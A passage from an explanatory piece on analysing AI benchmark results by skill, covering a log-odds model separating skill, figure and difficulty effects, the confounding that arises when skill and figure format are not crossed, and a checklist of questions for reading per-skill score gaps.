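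ln(p / (1 − p)) = general level + effect of the skill + effect of a figure + effect of difficulty

where p is the chance of a right answer. The model's results on all 932 M3Kang problems with figures help to estimate the effect of a figure, instead of just the 24 in algebra. The price is an assumption that a figure has the same effect, in log-odds, in every skill. Adding a separate figure effect for each skill removes the assumption, but then the estimate for algebra depends mostly on those 24 problems again.

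Neither method can make up for a combination of skill and format that the benchmark doesn't test. For example, on a benchmark with no text-only geometry, a model might get 80% of text-only algebra problems, 60% of algebra problems with figures and 45% of geometry problems with figures. If figures lower the score as much in geometry as in algebra, the model would get 65% of text-only geometry problems (or 69%, if the drop is equal in log-odds). But it might also get 80%, with no weakness in geometry except when there is a figure. Both explanations fit the results perfectly, and adding more items of the existing kinds would not show which is right.

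The problem is worse if every geometry item has a figure and no algebra item does. The data then can't separate the effect of the skill from the effect of the figure, because any split between them fits equally well. Regression software may still print an estimate, but that estimate reflects the program's defaults, not the model's abilities. Writing the missing items fixes this, possibly by turning existing figures into text descriptions. A hundred new text-only geometry problems would help separate the two effects more than a thousand more with figures.

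### A checklist for reading a breakdown

The first two questions take a minute to answer and are often enough to explain a surprising gap.

- How many items does each skill have, and how wide are the intervals?
- What share of each skill's items has a figure?
- What does each skill name cover, who applied the labels, and how often did they agree?
- Are the items in different skills equally hard for people?
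- How well do models do on the figure-based items without the figures?
- Did every skill have the same answer format, token limit and grader?
- Did the designers choose or remove items according to how models did on them, and which models did they use?
- Did the designers plan the comparison, or did they pick out the largest gap afterwards?
- Does the gap remain in standardised scores, and are there enough items in every cell behind them?
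- Can outsiders get the answers to individual items and check?
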